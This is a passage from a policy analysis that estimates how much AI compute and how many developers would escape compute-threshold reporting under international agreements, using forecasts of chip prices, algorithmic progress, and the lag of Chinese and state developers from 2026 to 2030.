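Linking many smaller sites would avoid the need for a single building. Based on the extrapolation from the DiLoCo results, spreading a run over 100 sites would waste about 60% of the compute and still leave the equivalent of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Getting the owners to cooperate would be harder, because they compete with one another, have different generations of chips, and bought those chips for other purposes. Covenant-72B's network, the largest of this kind so far, had the computing power of only about 310 H100s.

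Even a company that owns all its chips doesn't use them all for one training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that still holds, final runs get less than a quarter of the total. If the largest buyer of smuggled chips obtained a tenth of them and used a quarter of those for one model, it would have 16,500 H100-equivalents for the run and could reach about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a fortieth of the figure for the whole group. A government could gather more by ordering companies to hand over their machines, so the pooled figures come closest to being realistic for a state that treats AI as an emergency.

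Under the same assumptions, a developer could pass California's threshold with 19,500 H100-equivalents, far less than the whole pool. To rule out such a training run by counting chips alone, governments would have to account for all but 0.1% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and no public count is close to that precise.

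## What falling costs do to the blind spot

A count of chips shows how many operations outsiders could perform, but not how capable the resulting model would be. A developer that uses 19,500 H100-equivalents to reach California's threshold this year could do the same in 2028, and the 2028 model would be far more capable. Better chips are lowering the price of each operation, while better methods and data are reducing the number of operations needed for a given capability. Developers who can't buy the newer chips still benefit from better methods.

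### The price of an operation

Rahman assumes that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year, an earlier Epoch AI figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives 1.49 times, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. For the new figure, Epoch AI added up the performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided the total by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation.

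An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so the 2,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would have cost about $52 million, not counting servers and cables. At the new rate, the same performance would cost about $23 million two years later.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A forecast for any single year could therefore be far off, even if the long-run rate is right.

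Small developers may also get less performance per dollar than the average. Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to production cost, and Epoch AI counts them at that price. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave Google 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's best chip gave buyers 2.3 times as much. A developer under an export ban might see no fall in price.

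### The operations needed for a capability

Catch-up progress is much harder to measure. The usual figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about 3-fold each year between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a critical review, lists three sources that put the halving time for required compute at six to eight months, which is a roughly 3- to 4-fold fall each year.

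MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues that the true rate is much higher. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, it lists the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then draws the best-fitting line through them. The slope shows how much the compute needed for that score falls each year.

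The median fall across the levels is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is almost 60-fold. After considering other evidence, MIRI's author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year, though a single pair of models from one company can't show what is typical.

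Other estimates lie in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model of capability, compute and time, and estimates a 6-fold yearly fall. A check in the same paper, using much the same method as MIRI's, gives about 10-fold, with results for individual levels ranging from 2 to 400. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early 2026 survey of this research, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

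### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI's trend lines rest on very little data. Most pass through between two and eight models, and one score level implies a 2-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed, while another implies a 30,000-fold fall. Epoch AI gives an example of how such extremes arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement. The median is much less sensitive to such extremes than the average. When MIRI left out Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that critics considered unusually wasteful, the average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

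The statistical approach is also weak because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher cited in the same survey, argued that dropping this assumption could reduce some estimates by a factor of up to nine.

Contaminated benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is. A newer model is more likely to have seen the test questions during training, or to have been deliberately trained on similar ones. The survey treats this as a reason for only slightly more doubt about the high estimates, because newer models have also improved at tasks outside the tests.

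Some of the saving in training is also lost when the model is used. Newer models often "reason" at length before answering, which raises their scores without adding much to their training compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, was cheap to train but cost more to run than the larger model it beat. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall in the price of AI at 13-fold. Prices depend on competition as well as efficiency, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a 60-fold fall in training compute. Running costs matter less for dangerous uses that need only a few successful answers.

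Copying from stronger models is another large part of the gain. In an early demonstration of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability using 3% of its training compute. There is good reason to leave such cases out when measuring how quickly the science is advancing, but an estimate of the blind spot should include them, because developers outside any reporting duty can copy too. This part of the gain would run out if the leading developers stopped releasing better models.

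Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, modern methods would be over 20,000 times as efficient. Most of that gain would come from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. This is a bold extrapolation, because the largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP.

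If the finding holds, part of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and a developer whose runs stay the same size should expect slower progress. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates gains of only 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed. That is a useful lower figure for an isolated group, but it is too low for most unreached developers, who can use better data and copy from published models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence against projecting past rates forward.

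Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test. If the leading companies had to stop, outsiders with small clusters would therefore probably make fewer such advances on their own, although they could keep applying the ones already published.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in costs. The 3-fold figure is probably too low for developers who are catching up, because it leaves out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred. The 60-fold figure depends heavily on a few steep trend lines. A central rate of 10-fold a year seems reasonable, with 3-fold and 20-fold as alternatives.

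### From $10 billion to $100 million

The two falls multiply. Suppose that a capability costs $10 billion to train today and that an unreached developer has $100 million, half the value of one of the Pentagon's largest AI contracts. The cost has to fall 100-fold. At the older rates for both chips and methods, this takes:

ln(100) ÷ ln(1.37 × 3) ≈ 3.3 years

At MIRI's 20-fold rate, it takes 1.4 years. The table gives the time at other rates, using both figures for the price of an operation.

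| Yearly fall in operations needed | Basis | Years at 1.37 | Years at 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and size | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 3-fold | Older pre-training estimate | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200-fold | Top of MIRI's range | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The disagreement about chip prices hardly matters. The rate of catch-up progress matters a great deal, but mainly when it is low. Raising it from 3-fold to 10-fold saves well over a year, while raising it from 20-fold to 60-fold saves about four months.

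A developer that cannot buy new chips benefits only from better methods. The 2,000-chip cluster can perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, one thirty-third of the amount used to train Grok 4. Even under an embargo on chip sales, its owner could match Grok 4 a year and a half after that model's release if better methods cut the computation needed 10-fold a year, or a little over three years after if they cut it 3-fold a year.

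The owner could also train for longer. Rahman calculates that, at the older rates, no training run should last more than about four and a half months, because a run that started later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake it. The calculation adds the natural logarithms of the three growth rates and divides one year by the total:

1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.37 years

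The 3.5 is the yearly growth in spending on frontier training. An isolated developer with the same chips and budget every year would benefit from waiting only because methods improve 3-fold each year, so its longest sensible run would be about 11 months. It could perform almost four times as many operations in that time as in 90 days. Rahman adds that if an international agreement slowed research, evaders would have even more reason to train for a long time.

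### More developers at a fixed level, leaders further ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year. This helps everyone, including the companies with the largest budgets, so the leaders can stay ahead even as others match their earlier results.

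The leaders' budgets are also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Leading companies may also keep their best methods secret, which would deny outsiders part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on a training run this year and raises its budget 3.5-fold annually, while an outsider spends $100 million every year. For both, chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods improve 10-fold. The outsider starts about 14 months behind. It matches the leader's present model after 1.7 years, as in the table, but by then it is about 20 months behind because the leader's budget has kept growing.

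The outsider has become less of a concern when measured by how far it lags behind the leader. But if the leader's present model is good enough for an attack, the outsider has gone from harmless to dangerous on the fixed-capability test.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and that governments should use the time before it spreads. Companies could test for the danger and share their findings. They could also use their stronger models to build defences, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Defence may be much harder in biology, where an attacker could have a lasting advantage. There is also almost no time to prepare if a leading company publishes its model's weights, since others can then use the model without paying to train it.

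### Whether the gap closes

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that small developers will eventually catch up. They call a model "meek" if its developer trains it on a fixed budget. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 every year with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.6-fold annually. They measure the models by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

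Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, write the gap between the two models as:

gap = A × (meek compute)^−α − A × (frontier compute)^−α

Here A and α are constants, and "compute" includes the benefit of better methods. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually shrink too, but it grows first. The follow-up reports that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes α about 0.15. If chips improve 1.49-fold and methods 3-fold a year, the gap would peak after about three years and still be nearly 40% of its peak after ten years. The gap can therefore persist well beyond the period that a monitoring agreement has to plan for.

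Fogelson and colleagues also show that the conclusion depends on the measure of capability. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, fixed-budget models eventually catch up. If it has no maximum, they catch up only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Their example is two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right more often. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be about as useful to this engineer as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and will always gain from a larger model. Similarly, the strongest chess programs keep improving against one another, but a program on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

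Many dangerous capabilities depend on reaching a fixed level of skill. Once a model can reliably guide a beginner through the key steps of making a biological weapon, for example, further improvement may add little to the harm. Other dangers have no obvious maximum, such as the number of targets a cyberattack can hit or how fast it adapts to defenders. In those cases, an outsider with last year's model might achieve little against defenders who have this year's.

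This brings the MIT argument close to that of Pilz and colleagues, who also expected small developers to catch up wherever performance has a ceiling. Both hold that fixed levels of capability spread, which is the point that matters most for the blind spot. Both also imply that restricting chips delays that spread. Fogelson and colleagues argue that compute controls only delay a restricted developer from reaching capabilities with a maximum, as long as that developer still benefits from some progress in chips or methods.

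The lag of open-weight models has shown no clear trend. This does not show whether the gap is closing, partly because many of these models come from well-funded companies whose budgets are not fixed.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

As compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, more training runs exceed any fixed number of operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts how many will. It projects that total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumes that 30% to 40% of it will go to training models for release, and divides that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

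Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and then estimated how many other models would come close to it. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year. The brackets show GovAI's 90% ranges and the span of Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios.

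| End of year | Above 10^25, GovAI | Above 10^26, GovAI | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

The forecasts are close for 2026, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is well above GovAI's. Their early agreement is weak evidence for either, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI's conservative scenario already looks too low. It assumes that the largest training cluster will cost no more than $30 billion by 2030, but Amazon's New Carlisle site had cost $35 billion by mid-2026. That figure probably includes more than the computing hardware.

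Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, and its ranges contained the true count for every threshold they checked from 2020 to 2023. This was a fairly easy test, because they had built the method from data for the same period. The estimate for the end of 2024, a year they had mostly left out of that data, is better evidence. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24.

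Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, mentioned earlier, is also consistent with GovAI's medians, which imply about 34 for mid-2025. Including the 22 uncertain cases would raise the total to 55. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Adding Grok 4 makes three, the bottom of GovAI's range for the end of 2025. Several other models on the list have no estimate, so the true number is probably higher. These figures are a poor guide to 2026, because companies have become more secretive while their training runs have grown.

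Five of the 33 models came from outside the United States and Europe. Four are Chinese, and the fifth belongs to Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Falling costs make it easier for other companies like Aramco, rich but new to AI, to train large models in countries with no reporting duty.

Both forecasts cover models that become public, whether or not a law requires anyone to report them, and neither counts unreported models separately. They are therefore better suited to estimating how many models exist in total than how many a regulator would miss. Epoch AI states that its data leave out models that nobody has revealed. A classified military model would not appear, nor would one that a company kept for its own use.

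The forecasts also miss many published models that are well below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them had a compute estimate and were notable enough for its main database. It warns that true totals could be four times its projections once a threshold is a hundred to a thousand times below the largest run. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is moving into that range. Grok 4 used 50 times as much compute, and at the usual growth of 5-fold a year the largest runs of 2026 would have used far more. GovAI's forecast of 165 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028 could therefore be a serious undercount, even without including secret models.

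### Fixed, rising and falling thresholds

Regulators can leave a threshold where it is, raise it as the largest training runs grow, or lower it as capabilities take less compute to reach. The table follows a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, assuming that catch-up progress cuts the compute it needs 10-fold a year and the largest runs grow 5-fold a year.

| Years from now | Compute the capability needs | Fixed threshold | Rising threshold | Falling threshold |
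|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 10^23 |

Under a fixed threshold, regulators have more work every year, and this capability still falls below the threshold. After one year, a developer could reach the capability with a tenth of the compute that triggers a report. At 3-fold progress a year, that reduction would take about two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, who calls hard-coded ones short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Letting a finished model reason for longer can also make it more dangerous without adding training compute.

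A rising threshold solves the workload problem. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This would suit a regulator that mainly wants to watch the leaders. But, as Dean Ball warned, raising a threshold lets capable models fall below it, so the law widens the blind spot as well as technical progress. In the table, the threshold after three years is over 100,000 times the compute needed for the original capability.

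*The Closing Window* argues for the opposite approach, lowering the threshold whenever catastrophically dangerous models can be trained below it. The rule then continues to cover models of the same capability, but the number of developers who must report grows quickly. By the third year, the threshold in the table is 10^23 FLOP, a level that hundreds of published models had already passed in 2025. Most of these models are harmless, and many of their developers have no legal department. Lowering the threshold also has no effect on developers in states that don't take part.

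Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that four name a compute limit above which training would be illegal. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. With 10-fold catch-up progress a year, the highest limit would permit the same capabilities three years earlier than the lowest.

The draft by Scher and colleagues, the strictest of the four, also regulates any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of exactly 16 could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 operations in 90 days at 50% utilisation in 8-bit format. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, the most the draft allows, would come within reach of such a cluster in about 11 months if progress is 10-fold a year, or just under two years if it is 3-fold. The draft's limit on cluster size would have to keep falling along with its limit on training.

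The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and one sensible compromise would be to set two thresholds. Developers near the frontier would give advance notice of their training runs, under a threshold that rises with the largest models. Smaller developers above a lower, falling threshold would send only a short notice and the results of a few tests for dangerous abilities. Kumar and Manning similarly advise governments to lighten duties for less risky models while governments expand their capacity to handle reports.

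Regulators cannot keep lowering a compute threshold forever. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single H100 can perform about 7.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be trained on a single H100 in that time in a little over four years. At 3-fold a year, it would take almost nine. Progress may well slow before then, since some of the gains seem to appear only in large training runs, and nobody has shown how capable a model that small can be.

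## A worked estimate for 2026, 2028 and 2030

An estimator can work out the size of the blind spot with two short calculations, one for computing capacity and one for capability. The calculation for capacity is:

missed share = non-party share + party share × fraction inside parties that owes no report

The non-party share is the part of the world's AI computing capacity that belongs to states outside the arrangement, and the party share is the rest. The last fraction covers developers who have no legal duty to report even though their state participates, such as exempt military projects and companies below the thresholds.

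### The share of computing capacity

Epoch AI puts about 72% of capacity in the United States, 10% in China and 18% everywhere else. Suppose that developers who owe no report hold 10% of the capacity inside parties. If only China stays out, the arrangement misses 19%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

The table repeats the sum for two other arrangements and for other values of the assumed 10%.

| Fraction inside parties that owes no report | Only China stays out | Only the US and China join | Only the US stays out |
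|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% | 73% |
| **10%** | **19%** | **26%** | **75%** |
| 25% | 33% | 39% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 86% |

The 10% is a guess. Known public machines account for perhaps 2% to 5% of world capacity, and the rest of the 10% is an allowance for secret machines, start-ups and small open-weight developers. *The Closing Window* warns that states may hold large numbers of chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them, which would raise the fraction.

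A figure of 50% is also defensible if it counts all the capacity that the five leading American developers don't use. They used about 6 million of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, which left roughly half or more of the world's capacity for other uses. Epoch AI thinks that cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers could account for up to another 5%. Much of the remainder is used to choose adverts or answer questions. Those chips should be included in an estimate of how much hardware could be turned to training, but not in an estimate of how much unreported training is going on.

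China's share also depends on which chips are counted. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, not counting smuggled chips. Starting from 5% instead of 10% lowers the missed share from 19% to about 15%. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to those in China puts China's share at 14% to 22% and raises the missed share to between 23% and 30%.

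The last column of the table is probably too high, because it treats every American developer as invisible. Those that sell large models in Europe still have to notify the European Commission. If such companies used half of American capacity, and the Commission learned about everything they trained, the missed share would fall to 39%:

0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.10 ≈ 0.39

The Commission would not in fact learn about everything, so the answer lies somewhere between 39% and 75%.

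### Counting each project once

If a state laboratory in a non-party country publishes its model's weights, it is a non-party developer, a state project and an open-weight developer. Adding up separate estimates for these three groups would count it three times.

We can avoid this by asking three questions about every project, in the same order, and stopping at the first yes: Is the developer in a non-party? Is it a state project that owes no report? Is it some other developer that owes no report? The laboratory is in a non-party, so we stop at the first question.

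In a hypothetical world with one million H100-equivalents, non-parties hold 100,000. State projects hold 50,000, of which 20,000 are in non-parties. Open-weight developers below the thresholds hold 60,000, of which 30,000 are in non-parties and another 5,000 belong to state laboratories inside parties. Simple addition gives 210,000, or 21%, but it counts the overlaps more than once. Using the questions, we count 100,000 in the first group, 30,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third, for a total of 155,000, or 15.5%. The formula gives the same result, since the last two groups make up 6.1% of the 900,000 inside parties.

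If China stays out, its many open-weight developers are already in the non-party share, and only those elsewhere belong in the fraction.

An estimator who counts the chips Tencent rents in Japan as part of China's total has to subtract them from Japan's. Decentralised networks are hard to assign because their members may live in both parties and non-parties, but the existing networks are too small for the choice to affect the estimate.

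### Carrying the shares forward

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. In this forecast, growth slows from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold, mainly because chipmakers run short of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Making the forecast's chips would take about half of those machines' output.

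China's share rises from 11% to 15% over the period, and the American share ends just under 70%. Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls to a little over 5%. The rest of the world reaches about 11%.

These shares measure electrical power, so they overstate China's share of computing capacity, because its chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031 puts China's present share at about 5% in H100-equivalents. The table below therefore starts from Epoch AI's 10% and raises it by the same proportion as the forecast, to 12% in 2028 and 13% in 2030. For total capacity, the table assumes that growth slows steadily and that chips do a third more work per watt each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. All figures are for the start of the year.

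| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, gigawatts | 30 | 125 | 300 |
| World capacity, H100-equivalents | 20 million | 150 million | 630 million |
| Missed if only China stays out | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Missed if only the US and China join | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Missed if only the US stays out | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| H100-equivalents missed if only China stays out | 3.8 million | 31 million | 140 million |

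Other forecasts put the 2028 total somewhat lower. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, implies about 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's recent figure for the computing power of newly sold chips, would lead to 125 million. The 2030 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The shares of capacity missed barely change in four years, but the amount missed grows more than thirtyfold. By 2030, one-thousandth of the world's capacity would be 630,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than xAI used in total at the end of 2025. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that there could be enough untracked chips for a large training run even if governments could easily find most of the world's stock.

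Countries with little capacity today may also add a lot of it. Europe 2031 lists a planned 5-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates, more than two and a half times the power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Such projects often deliver less than promised, but the UAE's decision to join or stay out could still matter more than its current share of capacity suggests.

China's share is the least certain part of the forecast. Huawei's dependence on foreign memory could push it down, while smuggling, rentals or a change in American export policy could push it up. If China's share in 2030 is between 5% and 22%, the missed share would be 15% to 30%. The agreement could also change these numbers. *The Closing Window* points out that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts.

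### How soon an unreached developer arrives

For capability, the useful figure is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the best-funded unreached developer reaching it too:

years = ln(R) ÷ ln(a × g)

R is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the unreached developer's when the leader reaches the capability, a is the yearly fall in the compute needed for that capability, and g is the yearly growth in the unreached developer's computing power. The formula assumes that both developers use the same fraction of their chips for training and that good methods spread quickly.

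OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the largest Chinese developer, so suppose it had 250,000, an eighth of the roughly 2 million in China. R is then about 7. If the developer's computing power grows as fast as the world's, 2.7-fold a year, and methods improve 10-fold, it arrives after about seven months:

ln(7) ÷ ln(10 × 2.7) ≈ 0.59 years

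The table also covers a state laboratory that has no duty to report. The laboratory starts with a machine the size of El Capitan, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, and its computing power grows 1.8-fold a year, as that of public machines did until 2025. Each row gives the number of months a developer takes to match a capability that the leader reaches at the start of that year.

| Developer and year | Slow (3-fold) | Central (10-fold) | Fast (20-fold) |
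|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, 2026 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Chinese company, 2028 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Chinese company, 2030 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| State laboratory, 2026 | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| State laboratory, 2028 | 35 | 21 | 17 |
| State laboratory, 2030 | 37 | 22 | 17 |

The later rows assume that the leader has 20 million H100-equivalents in 2028, based on OpenAI's data centre plans, and then keeps the same share of the world total. The Chinese company keeps its share throughout. The waits grow mainly because the leader pulls further ahead at first and chip growth then slows for everyone.

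The estimated lag of seven months is close to observed lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The match is reassuring but partly luck, since the 250,000 figure is an assumption.

The lag also depends on the capability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that China's supposed lag of six to 12 months might have collapsed when Kimi K3 appeared in July. K3 had finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of text models. But in joint British and American cyber tests, whose results came out a week later, K3 scored 32.2% while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A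 health ministry or cybersecurity agency should use the lag for the capability it is worried about, if anyone has measured that lag.

The state laboratory needs 15 months to train its own equivalent of a 2026 frontier model, but it can get one sooner by downloading published weights. Open-weight models have been arriving four to seven months behind the frontier. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the laboratory's wait could roughly double or more, even though its own chips had not changed.

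### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI ranked the inputs to its forecast of large models by moving each one from its lowest to its highest plausible value while holding the others fixed. The table uses the same method. It starts from an arrangement without China in 2026, which leaves out 19% of capacity and a developer seven months behind the leader.

| Input | Range | Missed share | Wait in months |
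|---|---|---|---|
| Which large states join | The three arrangements above | 19–75% | 0–15 |
| Fraction inside parties that owes no report | 2–50% | 12–55% | Usually no change |
| Definition of China's share | 5–22% | 15–30% | No direct change |
| Computing power of the largest Chinese project | 25,000–1 million H100-equivalents | No change | 2–15 |
| Yearly fall in compute needed | 2- to 200-fold | No change | 4–14 |
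| Growth of the Chinese company's computing power | None to 2.7-fold a year | No direct change | 7–10 |
| Year of the estimate | 2026–2030 | 19–22% | 7–10 |

Membership has the largest effect on both measures. For the missed share, the fraction inside parties has the next largest effect, well ahead of the definition of China's share. This is inconvenient because people have studied the exemptions much less closely than the geography of chips. If the United States stays out, the fraction matters far less, since it applies to only 28% of world capacity.

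After membership, the wait depends most on how many chips one project can gather. The AI Futures Project expected China to keep about 12% of the world's computing power but to unify more of it. If half of China's 2 million H100-equivalents went to a single project, the wait would fall from seven months to two, while the missed share would stay at 19%. A state laboratory could cut its wait from 15 months to nine or ten by using its whole machine for one training run, since leading developers seem to use less than a quarter of their computing power for final runs.

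The rate of catch-up progress is nearly as important. The 2- to 200-fold range in the table is MIRI's. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a slower range of 2- to 6-fold, from a 2024 study. In the online discussion of MIRI's estimate, a critic who considered the method unreliable still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the year to September 2026, with an 80% range of about 4- to 60-fold. Some people on both sides could therefore accept a central rate of 10-fold, though it may be too fast for a small developer if many of the gains appear only in large training runs.

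An embargo that cut off all new chips would lengthen the Chinese company's wait by only three months at the central rate, from seven to ten, but by ten months at the slow rate, from 11 to 21. The value of an embargo therefore depends heavily on how fast methods improve. An embargo would also add more to the wait for each later capability, because the leader's computing power would keep growing.

The ranking can change with the date and the question. In Epoch AI's forecast, the number of models close to the largest training run mattered a great deal at first but hardly at all by 2030, because 10^26 FLOP would be far below the frontier by then. Anyone who updates the figures should therefore redo the ranking too.

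### Signs of a bad estimate

A single headline percentage is the easiest sign of a poor estimate to spot. "The system would cover 81% of AI development" could describe the arrangement without China, but it doesn't show the 3.8 million H100-equivalents left out, or a developer perhaps seven months behind the leader. A usable estimate includes the measure, the date, the states that join and the assumed fraction inside parties.

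Some estimates of the total number of models count only announced ones. Epoch AI's forecasts, for example, leave out secret models and those without a compute estimate. Epoch recorded 70 notable new models for 2023, but only 44 had a compute estimate. It also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, whereas a regulator might want reports on both. Dividing the number of reported models by a total like this overstates coverage.

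Chip totals by owner or country can overstate or understate what a developer could build. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so an estimate based on ownership would credit that compute to xAI instead of Anthropic. A country's total is also a poor guide to how advanced its best developer is, because 2 million H100-equivalents could support one project near the frontier or 40 that are each about a year behind.

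The last common mistake is to assume that a fixed compute threshold marks the same level of danger over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must cover more and more compute, or cover a great deal from the start, to keep detecting training to the same level of capability. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 would need only about 10^22 in 2030 at the central rate, or about 10^24 at the slow rate. An estimate for 2030 that counts only developers above 10^26 FLOP would leave out almost everyone who could reach that capability by then.

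## Finding unreported developers by other means

A monitoring body can learn about some developers that never report to it. If China stayed out in 2026, company reports would miss about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, but researchers already know who owns many of those chips and have satellite images of some of the buildings that house them. Harack and colleagues point out that states can observe one another's investment in computing and power in broad terms without anyone's cooperation. Smaller sites, secret projects and the purpose of a computation are much harder to observe.

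The table sets out five kinds of evidence. Apart from the figure for satellite images, the scales are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Developers it reveals best | Scale at which it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
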